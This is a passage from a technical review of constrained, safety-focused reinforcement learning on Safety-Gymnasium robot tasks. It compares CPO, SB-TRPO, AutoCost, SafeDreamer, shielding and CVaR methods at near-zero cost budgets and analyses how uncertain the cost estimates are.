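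On Hopper Velocity, CPO had a safety probability of 1.0, so almost every batch would have met the budget. CPO could therefore optimize for reward, and its return was 880. The same reasoning does not explain Swimmer Velocity, where CPO's safety probability was 0.99. About four batches in five should have been free of violations by the end of training, yet CPO's return was −3.8. Recovery steps earlier in training may have left the agents with a poor policy that later training did not fix.

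Wagner and colleagues also measured the angle between each policy update and the reward gradient, which is the direction in the network's parameters that raises return fastest. A small enough update should raise return if this angle is below 90 degrees and lower it if the angle is above 90. The angles were mostly around or above 90 degrees for CPO and C-TRPO, and mostly between 60 and 70 for SB-TRPO on Car Circle. Wagner and colleagues conclude that CPO and C-TRPO spend considerable time in recovery.

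The angles near 90 degrees are good evidence that reward had little influence on CPO's updates, but only indirect evidence that recovery steps were the reason. The policy network has thousands of parameters, and two unrelated directions in a space that large are almost always close to perpendicular, so updates that did not depend on reward would be expected to produce angles like these. Such an angle does not mean that an update works against reward.

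### Lost practice near hazards

An agent that avoids hazards also collects less of the data it needs to learn to pass them. CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and the other algorithms in the zero-budget comparison are on-policy, meaning they learn from episodes the current policy has just produced and then discard them. If the agent in the two-state example enters the second state in 1% of episodes and each update uses 20 episodes, it visits that state once every five updates on average. If it chooses wrongly on half of those visits, it sees an average of one mistake every ten updates. With the same error rate, an agent that enters the state in every episode sees an average of ten mistakes per update.

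An agent that avoids hazards because it handles them badly may therefore keep avoiding them, since it gets too little practice to improve. A Lagrangian agent with λ = 35 would start visiting the second state again if its mistake rate fell below 3%, but it has few chances to lower that rate.

The cost signal makes this worse. Wagner and colleagues point out that a robot in the Goal and Push tasks incurs no cost when it narrowly misses a hazard, so most updates contain little information about near misses. Random exploration does not easily replace the missing practice either, because the noise in SafePO's default policy is the same in every state. The robot therefore cannot both experiment in open space and steer precisely beside a hazard.

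This explanation is an inference from how the algorithms work, and the experiments do not isolate it. Liu and colleagues' results on PointGoal1 partly fit it. Their off-policy algorithms reuse stored experience, so an agent that has become cautious can still learn from earlier trips past hazards, and TD3-Lag kept nearly all its return at a budget of 5. But SAC-PID, which is also off-policy, lost more than half of its return, so stored experience alone does not prevent the problem. A more direct test would start some training episodes beside hazards and check whether inactive agents resume the task.

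### What inactive agents do

Wagner and colleagues recorded videos of trained agents on three tasks. Few of the unproductive agents simply stood still.

On Car Circle, CPO and C-TRPO agents moved back and forth near the centre and rarely crossed a boundary. Wagner and colleagues think these agents never fully learned the connection between circling and reward. P3O, CUP and PPO-Lagrangian agents learned to circle but had trouble staying inside the boundaries.

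On Car Goal, CPO and C-TRPO agents stayed away from both the goals and the hazards. TRPO-Lagrangian agents accomplished little and still did not avoid hazards reliably. P3O agents had begun to navigate the area but occasionally moved recklessly.

On Swimmer Velocity, CPO and C-TRPO agents sometimes stayed in place and sometimes swam backwards. Swimming backwards suggests that reward had almost no influence on the updates, so nothing corrected a drift in the wrong direction. Caution explains it less well, because an agent that stays in place also keeps to the speed limit and does not lose reward.

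Retreating makes more sense on the Goal tasks, because a robot with random noise in its actions cannot stand perfectly still and may drift into a nearby hazard. Moving away from the hazard can lower the robot's expected cost, but it also lowers the return. A robot that never reaches a goal and ends 1.5 units farther from it than it started has a return of −1.5, which was CPO's average on Point Goal.

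With a penalty as heavy as λ = 35, an agent benefits from giving up 1.5 of return if doing so lowers its expected cost by 0.043 per episode. An agent incurs that much cost on average if it spends 70 steps in a hazard about once every 1,600 episodes.

### The score of a robot that never moves

A robot that takes no action is a natural baseline for these results. Its approximate scores follow from the rules of each task:

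| Task | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, Push | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 0 | 0, if it starts inside the boundaries |
| Button | 0 | 0, unless a gremlin can reach its starting position |
| Swimmer Velocity | about 0 | 0 |
| Hopper Velocity | small and positive | about 0 |

Hopper is an exception because it cannot stand without control. It earns a little reward for each step until it falls and the episode ends.

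Wagner and colleagues' tables do not include a motionless robot, but one that incurred no cost on Point Goal would beat CPO on both return (0 against −1.5) and cost (0 against 9.3). It would also have a higher safety probability and a higher safe reward. C-TRPO, PCPO and CPPO-PID also had negative returns and positive costs on this task. Doing nothing would have been safer and more productive than what these agents did, so calling them safe but unproductive is too generous.

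Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar comparison on SafeLife, a different suite in which agents should avoid side effects. On the task of creating patterns, every agent in a sweep of penalties had a negative combined score for reward, speed and side effects. A dummy agent that took no actions did better than all of them. On the easier task of removing patterns, the trained agents tended to have high positive scores.

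Two baselines would be useful to test on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks. One is a robot that takes no action, and the other is a robot whose average action is zero but which has the same random noise as the trained agents. Any extra cost the second robot incurs would come from the noise alone.

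## Methods that keep reward while lowering cost towards zero

With a cost budget of zero, several agents did worse on Point Goal than a robot that never moves. Researchers have tried to fix this by changing how each update balances reward against cost, by penalising the agent before it reaches a hazard, and by using a model of the environment to predict or block unsafe actions.

### Requiring only part of the possible cost reduction

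In Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO), Wagner and colleagues replace CPO's recovery step with a milder requirement. Each update must reduce expected cost by at least a fraction β of the largest reduction possible within the trust region. Among the policies that meet this requirement, the update selects the one with the highest return.

If the current cost is 20 and the lowest reachable cost is 12, then with β = 0.75 the new cost can be at most 20 − 0.75 × 8 = 14. With β = 1, it would have to be 12. When zero cost is out of reach, the update with β = 1 is the same as CPO's recovery step, except that it chooses the policy with the highest reward among those with equally low cost.

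The milder requirement helps in the two-state example, where the agent enters the second state with probability x and makes a mistake there with probability y. CPO's recovery step never raises x. For very small updates and a discount factor close to 1, the idealised SB-TRPO update raises x whenever

β < √((1 − y) / (1 − xy)).

At x = y = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.82, which is above β = 0.75, so the agent makes fewer mistakes in the second state and goes there more often. At y = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.43, so x falls at first. But the right-hand side approaches 1 as y approaches zero, so x eventually starts to rise for any β below 1.

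Wagner and colleagues prove a general version of this for tasks with finitely many states and actions. If every update is exact, the expected cost converges to the lowest that any policy can achieve. If β is also below 1, the return converges to the highest possible at that cost. Where zero cost is possible, the return therefore converges to J*(0), the best return at a budget of zero. The three-route robot would still end up stationary unless it had a riskless detour. The theorem does not cover the benchmark tasks, which have continuous states and actions, and it gives no rate of convergence.

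### Mixing a reward step with a safety step

Wagner and colleagues cannot solve for the exact update with a large neural network, so they compute two steps and mix them. The reward step Δr is the change to the network that should raise return the most within the trust region, and the safety step Δc is the one that should lower cost the most. The update is

Δ = (1 − μ)Δr + μΔc, with μ = (a + βb) / (a + b),

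where a is the predicted rise in cost from the reward step and b is the predicted fall in cost from the safety step. If the reward step alone already lowers cost by βb or more, μ is 0.

If β = 0.7, a = 1 and b = 2, then μ = (1 + 1.4)/3 = 0.8, and the predicted change in cost is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.4, which is 70% of the largest possible reduction. If the reward step would raise return by 5 and the safety step would lower it by 0.5, the mixed step raises return by 0.6. If the safety step would instead lower return by 2, the mixed step lowers it by 0.6. Wagner and colleagues guarantee that a small enough step does not reduce return, but only when the safety step does not work against reward.

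The mixed step can favour reward less than the exact update does. In the two-state example with x = y = 0.5 and β = 0.75, the exact update raises x immediately, but the mixed step lowers it. In a numerical run of the mixed steps, x drops to about 0.43 and starts to rise only when y has fallen to about 0.1. The agent does recover, whereas under CPO's recovery steps x would keep falling towards 0.33.

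When a batch contains no violations, the estimated cost gradient is zero and the update is based only on reward. This hardly ever happens on Point Goal, where SB-TRPO completed 68% of episodes safely. If violations are independent, the chance of 20 safe episodes in a row is below one in 2,000. SB-TRPO's reward gains there must therefore come from batches with violations, for which CPO's updates would mostly not have taken reward into account.

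### SB-TRPO's scores

Wagner and colleagues used β = 0.75 on every task, with the same 20 million training steps and five seeds as for the existing algorithms.

| Task | Return | Cost | Safety probability | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 7.5 |
| Point Goal | 2.4 | 18 | 0.68 | 1.6 |
| Car Goal | 2.1 | 18 | 0.66 | 1.4 |
| Point Push | 0.43 | 8.0 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
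| Car Push | 0.53 | 14 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Hopper Velocity | 860 | 0.00028 | 1.0 | 860 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 49 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 48 |

SB-TRPO's return was positive on all seven tasks, but its cost was close to zero only on Car Circle and Hopper. Its clearest success was on Car Circle, where CPO completed the same share of episodes safely but had a return of only 0.96 and a cost of 0.98. On Hopper, CPO did about as well as SB-TRPO. On Swimmer, P3O had more than twice SB-TRPO's return and a quarter of its cost, but violated the speed limit in 12% of episodes, compared with 2% for SB-TRPO.

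On Point Goal, almost a third of SB-TRPO's episodes contained a violation, so it is far from solving the task at a budget of zero. Its return was still high for its cost of 18. A robot that followed the FOCOPS policy in 20% of episodes and stood still in the rest would have the same cost but a return of only 1.3.

The advantage is much smaller when measured by violating episodes instead of unsafe steps. Using FOCOPS in 32% of episodes would give a safety probability of at least 0.68 and a return of 2.1, close to SB-TRPO's 2.4. SB-TRPO improves on this mixture mainly because its violations are shorter, lasting about 56 steps on average, compared with more than 100 for FOCOPS.

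On the Push tasks, the returns are below 1, the bonus for getting the box to the goal once. Most episodes therefore probably ended without the box reaching the goal, and the agents did little better than a motionless robot.

Wagner and colleagues also trained SB-TRPO for 125% longer on Point Button, and both reward and safety kept improving. The scores after 20 million steps may therefore understate what the method can do.

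### How β moves the trade-off

When Wagner and colleagues varied β from 0.6 to 0.9, the trained agents lay close to a straight line on a plot of reward against safety probability. Higher values of β gave safer agents with less reward. The existing algorithms mostly fell below this line or had negative rewards. A designer can therefore use β to balance reward against safety, but β does not correspond to any particular level of cost. For example, setting β to 0.9 does not guarantee that 90% of episodes will be safe.

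Wagner and colleagues conclude that SB-TRPO is not overly sensitive to β. Their results for a variant of the algorithm suggest otherwise on the Goal tasks. The main version estimates the effect of each action from the totals observed in the episode. The variant also trains a critic, a second network that predicts future reward and cost. Its safe reward and safety probability were:

| Task | β = 0.75 | β = 0.8 |
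|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 5.0, 0.51 | 1.7, 0.69 |
| Car Goal | 5.9, 0.40 | 2.3, 0.62 |
| Car Circle | 10.2, 0.96 | 8.0, 0.99 |

On both Goal tasks, raising β by 0.05 removed more than 60% of the safe reward. Standing still in more episodes would have gained the same safety and kept more of that reward. On Car Goal, a robot that used the β = 0.75 policy in 63% of episodes and stood still in the rest would match the 0.62 safety probability of the agent trained at β = 0.8, with a safe reward of about 3.7 instead of 2.3. The mixture would still be ahead, by about 3.2 to 2.7, if the safe reward were at the low end of its reported range for the β = 0.75 policy and at the high end for the β = 0.8 agent. Trained agents can therefore show a near-linear trade-off without being on the optimal frontier.

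The main version has no critic to train, so its updates took about a thirtieth of the time on Point Goal.

### Penalising the approach to a hazard

Under Safety Gym's usual cost signal, a robot incurs no cost for narrowly missing a hazard. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) first checked whether a simpler change would be enough, then added a second cost that the robot incurs before a violation.

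One idea was to set the cost limit below zero. At a limit of −1.0, CPO reached zero violations but lost much of its reward. No policy can meet a negative limit when costs cannot be negative, so CPO optimized only for lower cost throughout training. The same change made no visible difference to PPO-Lagrangian.

They also tried adding a cost for every step that took the robot closer to the nearest obstacle. CPO again became safe but earned little reward, while PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations with a satisfactory return. A version that also gave a negative cost for moving away failed with both algorithms. Negative costs could then offset positive ones, so the robot could meet a total of zero without staying out of hazards.

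AutoCost searches for the added cost automatically. A small network with 41 adjustable numbers reads only the lidar signals for obstacles and outputs a cost that is never negative. The search then works as follows:

1. Generate 50 of these networks at random.
2. For each network, train one CPO agent and one PPO-Lagrangian agent on the sum of the original cost and the added cost.
3. Keep the 10% of networks whose agents have the lowest original cost. If more than 10% reach zero violations, keep those with the highest reward.
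4. Make new networks by adding random noise to the survivors' numbers or rescaling them, and repeat from step 2.

He and colleagues ran the search on a Goal task with hazards and the Point robot. None of the first 50 networks produced zero violations, but later generations contained more and more that did. They then tested the successful network with the highest reward on Push, with pillars in place of hazards, and on the Car and Doggo robots. These tests used a cost limit of zero and five seeds.

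With the added cost, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both converged to zero violations on the Point and Car tasks, which neither did without it. They also earned less reward than without it, which He and colleagues attribute to more cautious behaviour. On Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations with the added cost, but CPO did not learn to walk and earned no meaningful reward with or without it.

A map of the learned cost shows high values just outside a hazard, so the cost acts as a safety margin. He et al. compared it with margins they set by hand. A margin three times the normal size also eliminated violations, but the agent earned much less reward. The search had an advantage because it selected for reward among networks that were already safe.

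The original cost fell to zero, but the agents never brought the sum of the two costs down to its limit of zero. CPO's success is therefore surprising, because its recovery steps should have ignored reward throughout training. Approximations in the implementation may have let reward influence the updates anyway. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, CPO agents in the older suite had also kept pursuing reward under a zero budget.

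He and colleagues measure hazard cost by how deep the robot is inside the hazard, so their costs are not comparable with the usual ones. Twelve steps at a depth of 0.1 give a total cost of 1.2 instead of the usual 12. A cost of zero means no hazard entry under either rule, but an average slightly above zero could include more unsafe steps than the same figure would under the usual rule.

### Planning with a learned model

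An agent that can predict the consequences of its actions can find out that an action is unsafe without entering a hazard. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) trains a world model, a neural network that predicts future observations, rewards and costs from the agent's actions. The model learns from the agent's stored experience.

In one version of SafeDreamer, the agent plans before every action. It samples about 500 sequences of 15 actions, predicts the reward and cost of each, and discards those whose predicted cost is over the limit. It then selects the remaining sequences with the highest predicted reward, samples new ones similar to them, and repeats the process six times. Finally, it takes the first action of one of the resulting sequences.

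If too few sequences are within the limit, the planner selects for low cost alone, much like CPO's recovery step. But the planner makes this choice for one situation at a time, so once the robot has moved away from the hazard, the planner can select for reward again without undoing a change to a policy network.

Another version, BSRP-Lag, uses the world model only during training. It trains a policy on imagined sequences of 15 steps and adjusts a Lagrange multiplier. The trained policy then acts without planning, which is faster.

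Huang and colleagues set the cost limit to 2 on tasks with camera input because the world model may predict a very small positive cost even when the robot is safe, so a limit of zero could rule out every action sequence. BSRP-Lag worked with a zero limit on some of these tasks, but it needed more data. For tasks with numerical sensor input, they set the limit to zero and calculated cost from the predicted observation instead of the network's direct cost prediction.

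On five camera-based Safety-Gymnasium tasks, BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier safe method based on a world model, with 94.3% less cost. On PointGoal1 and PointPush1, SafeDreamer matched the reward of DreamerV3, an algorithm that ignores cost, while keeping its own cost close to zero. This suggests that agents can reach near-zero cost on these level 1 tasks without losing much reward. However, lowering SafeDreamer's cost limit on PointGoal1 tended to reduce its reward.

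Huang and colleagues also report results for two racing tasks. In FormulaOne, a Safety-Gymnasium task, the agent must avoid barriers and fences. In Car-Racing, from a separate suite, the agent incurs a cost whenever a wheel skids.

| Task | DreamerV3: return, cost | BSRP-Lag: return, cost |
|---|---|---|
| FormulaOne | 32.2, 56.36 | 25.3, 0.43 |
| Car-Racing | 775.1, 580.1 | 763.1, 0.04 |

BSRP-Lag kept 79% of DreamerV3's return on FormulaOne and 98% on Car-Racing, with less than 1% of the cost on each.

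These results are not directly comparable with SB-TRPO's. Huang and colleagues gave the robot forward and rear camera views, rearranged the numerical state to make it easier to model, and repeated each chosen action for four steps. Three of the five camera-based tasks also used the Point robot at level 1, which is easier than the level 2 tasks in the SB-TRPO experiments. The other two were PointGoal2 and CarGoal1.

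The quality of the world model matters a great deal. When Huang and colleagues stopped training it to reconstruct its observations, cost on PointGoal1 did not fall. But an accurate model isn't enough. They also tested a planner that used the actual simulator to predict 15 steps ahead but did not estimate what would happen afterwards. It had trouble staying safe on PointButton1, where obstacles move. A sequence of actions that looks safe can put the robot in a position that it cannot escape a few steps later.

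### Building safety into the available actions

Yang and colleagues, whose results on Push appeared earlier, combine a learned policy with a trajectory optimiser. The policy proposes a movement, and the optimiser turns it into a path that avoids the obstacles. The policy can therefore be trained on the task without trading reward against cost. The robot succeeded in more than half of its episodes on the two level 2 tasks and incurred almost no cost.

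SB-TRPO's Point Push agent had a cost of 8.0 on a similar task. However, the comparison is biased towards Yang and colleagues' method, because they used a more lenient test and their optimiser has access to the obstacles' positions.

Shielding applies a similar idea to individual actions. Before the robot acts, a program called a shield checks the proposed action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Wagner and colleagues count probabilistic shielding, which Belardinelli, Goodall and colleagues published in 2025, as a method of this kind. They note that shields usually need an accurate model of the environment's dynamics and can take a lot of computation to run.

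When the risk limit is zero and the problem is finite, a simple algorithm can compute which states the shield should allow. It starts with all states that are not themselves unsafe, removes any state in which every action might lead outside the set, and repeats the removal until nothing changes. The shield then permits only actions that are certain to keep the robot in the remaining set. A robot that is 0.1 units from a hazard but needs 0.2 units to stop is outside this set, even though it has not yet incurred any cost.

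This shield requires a model of every state that might follow each action, but no information about reward. If the model is correct and the robot starts inside the set, the robot never incurs a cost, in training or afterwards. The guarantee fails if the model leaves out a possible outcome, such as a wheel slipping.

Allowing a small risk is harder than allowing none. Suppose a shield permits any action with at most a 1% chance of an accident. A robot that takes 100 actions, each with a 1% risk, has a 63% chance of at least one accident. To limit the risk over a whole episode, the shield needs the probability of each outcome and must track how much of the permitted risk remains.

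In the two-state example, a zero-risk shield would block the dangerous action in the second state. The agent would then have no reason to avoid that state and could learn from reward alone to enter it every time. But a shield cannot make a risky action safe, so if every useful option carries some risk, as for the original three-route robot, a zero-risk shield leaves the robot standing still.

Shields that need less prior knowledge usually give up part of the guarantee or cover fewer cases. According to He and colleagues, the earlier method ISSA guarantees no violations during learning but needs perfect predictions one step ahead. Another method, the safety layer, learns the dynamics but handles only linear cost functions.

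### Starting from a known safe policy

In their 2026 paper on learning with several objectives, Li and colleagues use a known safe policy as a fallback. Their algorithm calculates an upper estimate U of the cost of the policy it would like to try. If U exceeds the budget d, the algorithm uses the safe policy instead with probability

ψ = (U − d) / (U − γ),

where γ is now the safe policy's expected cost. It makes this choice at the start of an episode and keeps to it until the end.

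For the three-route robot, standing still is a known safe policy with γ = 0. If the upper estimate of the short route's cost is 12 and the budget is 5, the robot stands still with probability 7/12 and otherwise tries the short route, which keeps the expected cost at or below 5. With a budget of 0.1, it stands still in more than 99% of episodes, so it gathers little experience of anything else.

The performance guarantee weakens in the same way. The upper limit on how far the final policy falls short of the best contains a term proportional to 1/((d − γ)²√T), where T is the number of training episodes. If γ is 0, halving the budget makes this term four times as large, so compensating takes 16 times as many episodes. At a budget of zero, the guarantee doesn't apply. The algorithm also counts visits to each combination of state and action, so it would need major changes to run on tasks with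 continuous sensor readings.

### Better training or more information

The methods differ in what they need besides ordinary training on the benchmark.

| Method | Additional information or training |
|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | None, apart from a choice of β |
| AutoCost | 100 training runs per generation, and knowledge of which sensors detect obstacles |
| SafeDreamer | None in principle, but the tests used changed observations |
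| Trajectory optimisation | Obstacle positions and a way to plan the robot's movement |
| Zero-risk shield | Every possible result of each action, as far as it affects safety |
| Li and colleagues' algorithm | A safe policy and its expected cost |

SB-TRPO gives the clearest evidence that existing algorithms can fall short because of how they train. It used the same sensors, costs and number of steps as the other algorithms, so they could have reached its result on Car Circle too. AutoCost's agents also act on the usual sensors, so its search can find a better policy that ordinary training missed, though it needs much more computation.

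A planner with additional information establishes this less directly, because the best attainable return depends on what the agent can observe. A robot that knows the exact position of every obstacle may have safe options that a robot with only coarse lidar readings lacks. To find out how much of the planner's advantage comes from the information, researchers could give SB-TRPO or PPO-Lagrangian the same obstacle positions and retrain them at a budget of zero.

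## How uncertain the cost estimates are

An average cost near zero can come from many episodes with a little cost each or from a few with a lot. On the harder navigation tasks, it comes mostly from a few high-cost episodes, which makes the average hard to estimate accurately, both during training and in evaluation afterwards.

### Mostly zero, occasionally large

With a budget of zero, CPO's average cost on Point Goal was 9.3, all of it from the 14% of episodes with a violation. The published averages imply an average of about 66 unsafe steps per episode with a violation. Wagner and colleagues do not give the costs of individual episodes, so some of these episodes may have had 10 unsafe steps and others 300.

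Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, directly measured how unevenly cost is spread across episodes, though at the usual budget of 25. They ran each trained agent for 100 episodes and averaged the cost of the worst ten. The last column below, calculated from their averages, gives the share of total cost that came from those ten episodes.

| Algorithm and task | Return | Mean cost | Mean cost of worst 10% | Share of cost in worst 10% |
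|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 23% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 42% |
| CPO, PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 73% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal2 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 40% |
| SAC-Lagrangian, PointGoal2 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 89% |

The agents that earned the least reward had costs most concentrated in a few episodes. On PointGoal1, the CPO agents met the budget on average, and 90 of their 100 episodes had an average cost below 6, but the other ten averaged 139. The SAC-Lagrangian row is weaker evidence than the other rows because it comes from a single training run.

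A single bad episode shifts the average cost far less on Hopper Velocity, where PPO-Lagrangian's violating episodes had about 7 unsafe steps on average, compared with about 80 on Point Goal.

### The noise in an average

Suppose each of CPO's violating episodes on Point Goal cost exactly 66. The standard deviation of the cost of one episode is then

66 × √(0.14 × 0.86) ≈ 23.

The standard error of an average is its typical distance from the true value. It equals the standard deviation of the episode costs divided by the square root of the number of episodes. When the true average cost is 9.3, the standard error is about 5 for 20 episodes and 3 for 50. For the same policy, a batch of 20 episodes has an average cost of 6.6 with two violating episodes and 13.2 with four.

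Real violations vary in length, which adds to the noise. If the standard deviation of their lengths is as large as the mean, the standard deviation per episode rises from 23 to about 34, and the standard errors rise to 7.5 and 4.8. Estimating the average to within 10% (one standard error) would take about 600 episodes if all violations were the same length, and about 1,300 if their lengths varied this much.

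The relative error grows as agents get safer. If 1% of episodes contain a violation and each of those episodes still has a cost of 66, the true average cost is 0.66 per episode. The standard error over 50 episodes is then 0.93, which is larger than the average itself, and reducing it to 10% of the average takes about 9,900 episodes.

### What a training batch contains

In the zero-budget experiments, each update on Point Goal used 20 episodes. At a violation rate of 1%, the chance that none of them contains a violation is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Most updates would therefore have almost no direct information about cost. When a batch contains a violation, it usually contains only one, so the measured violation rate is 5% instead of 1%, and the measured cost is 3.3 instead of 0.66.

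In this example, a batch's average cost is either 0 or at least 3.3. The policy is within a budget of 1, but 82% of batches would show zero cost and the rest would show more than three times the budget. CPO relies on each batch's estimate, so it would keep switching between pursuing reward and cutting cost. A Lagrangian method with plain steps is more stable because its multiplier accumulates estimates over many batches, and their errors partly cancel.

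The direction of an update is as uncertain as its size. In the main version of SB-TRPO, which has no critic, a single violation raises the estimated cost of the actions before it, mostly those in roughly the previous 100 steps. Many of those actions may have been harmless, and 19 episodes without a violation give little evidence of which ones.

Larger batches would help, but they would leave fewer updates in the same number of training steps. If 1% of episodes contain a violation, a batch needs about 300 episodes, or 300,000 steps, to have a 95% chance of including at least one. The 20 million steps of training would then allow about 67 updates instead of 1,000. If only 1 in 10,000 episodes contained a violation, the whole training run would include about two.

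Wagner and colleagues found that SB-TRPO agents that had reached almost zero cost on Car Circle sometimes became unsafe again for a while. They attribute this to updates that do not account for how close a safe policy is to an unsafe one. They also suggest that sparse costs and noisy gradients partly explain why no algorithm came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. This is plausible, since all the algorithms trained on batches of the same size, but Wagner and colleagues did not test it by varying the batch size.

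### Errors in learned cost predictors

Most of these algorithms supplement the latest batch with a critic trained to predict future cost. The critic can retain information from earlier violations, but its predictions also contain errors. Yang and colleagues point out that underestimating cost can lead to an unsafe policy, while overestimating it can make the agent too cautious to explore or do the task well.

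A critic that is right on average can still underestimate the cost of the actions an agent chooses, because training favours the actions the critic rates as safest. Suppose ten actions each have a true expected cost of 1, and the critic's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the agent picks the action with the lowest estimate, that estimate will be about 0.23 on average, less than a quarter of the true expected cost.

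An agent that underestimates an action's cost should correct the estimate as it tries the action and observes the cost. But if the action causes a long violation only once in a hundred tries, the agent may take it dozens of times without seeing one. Overestimates can last even longer, because the agent avoids the action and collects no evidence that it is safe.

A given error in predicted cost matters more when the budget is small. An error of 1 is 4% of a budget of 25 but ten times a budget of 0.1. SafeDreamer used a limit of 2 on camera tasks because of small false predictions of cost.

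One way to detect errors in the cost estimates is to train several critics and measure how much their predictions differ. In OQ-SAC, which Tetteh and Fleming adapted from earlier work, the agent subtracts a multiple of this difference from the predicted cost while it collects data, so it explores actions that might be safe. The final policy learns from the critics' average prediction instead. Some errors can still go undetected, because the critics may all predict zero cost for a kind of violation that is absent from the stored experience.

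Yang and colleagues also tested the safety layer, which corrects actions using a learned model of cost. They trained the model on one million steps of random actions before starting ordinary training on PointPush1. The agent did no better than their planner-based method on either reward or cost. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning an accurate cost function, but do not report how accurate their model was.

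*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed case. Its agents adapt to an unfamiliar task by using a record of their earlier episodes, without changing the network's weights. One method, Safe AD, imitates a teacher's recorded attempts. Another, A-Lag, adds a predictor of each action's immediate cost and a multiplier that makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. After each episode, the multiplier rises if the actual cost was above the budget and falls if it was below.

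Raising the multiplier provably never raises the predicted cost of the next action, given the same history. The actual cost over an episode can still rise, because a different action leads to different situations later. On the Ant robot, which has to stay below a hidden speed limit, turning the multiplier on raised the average cost from 3.54 to 4.08.

### Constraints on the worst episodes

*Risk-sensitive Actor-free Policy via Convex Optimization* (2023) argues that training on average cost favours a policy with a slightly lower average even if its cost varies far more. A common alternative is to limit conditional value at risk (CVaR). For episode costs, CVaR at level α is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes, so the "worst 10%" column in the first table is CVaR at α = 0.1.

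Because costs cannot be negative, CVaR always lies between the average and the average divided by α:

E[C] ≤ CVaR_α ≤ E[C]/α.

CVaR is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. If no more than a fraction α of episodes incur any cost, the worst episodes include all of it, and CVaR is exactly E[C]/α. For example, when fewer than 10% of episodes incur cost, requiring the worst 10% to average at most 25 is the same as requiring all episodes to average at most 2.5. At a budget of zero, limits on CVaR and on average cost are identical. A CVaR limit can change which policies are acceptable when many episodes incur cost, but near zero it amounts to a lower budget on average cost, unless α is smaller than the fraction of episodes that incur cost.

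Training on CVaR requires an estimate of the whole distribution of cost. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), as *GIN* (2022) describes it, treats future cost as normally distributed and has its critic predict the mean and variance. For a normal distribution with mean Q and standard deviation σ,

CVaR_α = Q + σ·φ(z)/α,

where φ is the standard normal density and z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. At α = 0.1 the factor φ(z)/α is about 1.75.

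A cost that is nearly always zero is far from normally distributed. Suppose again that 1% of episodes cost 66 and the rest cost nothing. Even if the critic has the mean and variance exactly right, the normal approximation is too cautious at α = 0.1, where it gives a CVaR of about 12 instead of the true 6.6, and far too optimistic at α = 0.01, where it gives about 18 instead of 66.

A later version of WCSAC predicts a set of quantiles instead, which doesn't assume any particular shape. But quantiles can also miss rare events. Tetteh and Fleming used 32 of them in one of their methods. If these are evenly spaced in the usual way, the highest is at about the 98.4th percentile. All 32 would then be zero in any state where the chance of a later violation is below 1.6%, even if they were perfectly accurate.

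*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) limits the CVaR of the cost that may follow a given state and action, which differs from the CVaR of total episode cost. Cost critics usually predict discounted cost from a point partway through an episode, whereas test cost is the undiscounted sum over the whole episode. A policy can therefore meet the training constraint and still fail the test.

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) includes a Safety Gym comparison with WCSAC at α = 0.9, the setting with the best reward and cost. At this setting, WCSAC constrains the average cost of the worst 90% of episodes, which can be at most 11% higher than the average over all episodes. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how well WCSAC controls rare, large costs.

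Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of constraint, including a quantile critic and a multiplier driven by CVaR, but none brought the worst 10% of PointGoal1 episodes within a cost budget of 25. As they penalised cost more heavily, return fell towards zero, while the worst episodes still averaged a cost of more than about 130. Noise may have contributed, because the CVaR-driven multiplier used only the ten most recent training episodes, so its estimate for the worst 10% came from a single episode.

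It may still be possible on this task. Liu and colleagues' TD3-PID agents had a return of 22.8 on PointGoal1 at an average cost of 3.4, so their worst 10% of episodes averaged at most 34. That upper bound is slightly above 25, but far below anything in Tetteh and Fleming's experiments at a similar return. On the two speed-limit tasks where the worst episodes had the highest costs, Tetteh and Fleming succeeded with several methods. One was an ordinary Lagrangian method trained with a lower budget on average cost, as the relation between CVaR and the average would suggest.

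### What a clean test can establish

If n test episodes contain no violation, the true violation rate p may still be above zero. A 95% upper bound is the rate at which n clean episodes in a row would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

| Clean episodes | 95% upper bound on the violation rate | Steps, at 1,000 per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10,000 |
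| 50 | 5.8% | 50,000 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 200,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 30 million |

Showing that violations occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes therefore takes about 30,000 episodes, or 30 million steps, which is more than the 20 million that Wagner and colleagues used to train each agent. A single violation in those episodes would raise the upper bound to about 1.6 in 10,000. Tests this long would be impractical on most real robots but are feasible in simulation, since Ray and colleagues trained each Doggo agent for 100 million steps and testing requires no learning.

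The planner-based method of Yang and colleagues had a cost of 0.00 on four of the six Push tasks, tested with four seeds and 50 episodes per seed. If all 200 episodes on a task had no cost, the upper bound on the violation rate is 1.5% for the average of the four policies and 5.8% for any one policy. In a second test with longer episodes, two of those four tasks had nonzero costs, 0.03 on CarPush1 and 0.08 on PointPush2. An average of 0.08 over 200 episodes is 16 unsafe steps, which might all have come from one episode. The ten trials on the real robot also had no cost, which is compatible with a violation rate of up to 26%.

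These bounds apply only to a single policy that is no longer learning, on layouts drawn from the same distribution as in the test.

### Episodes, seeds and plus-or-minus figures

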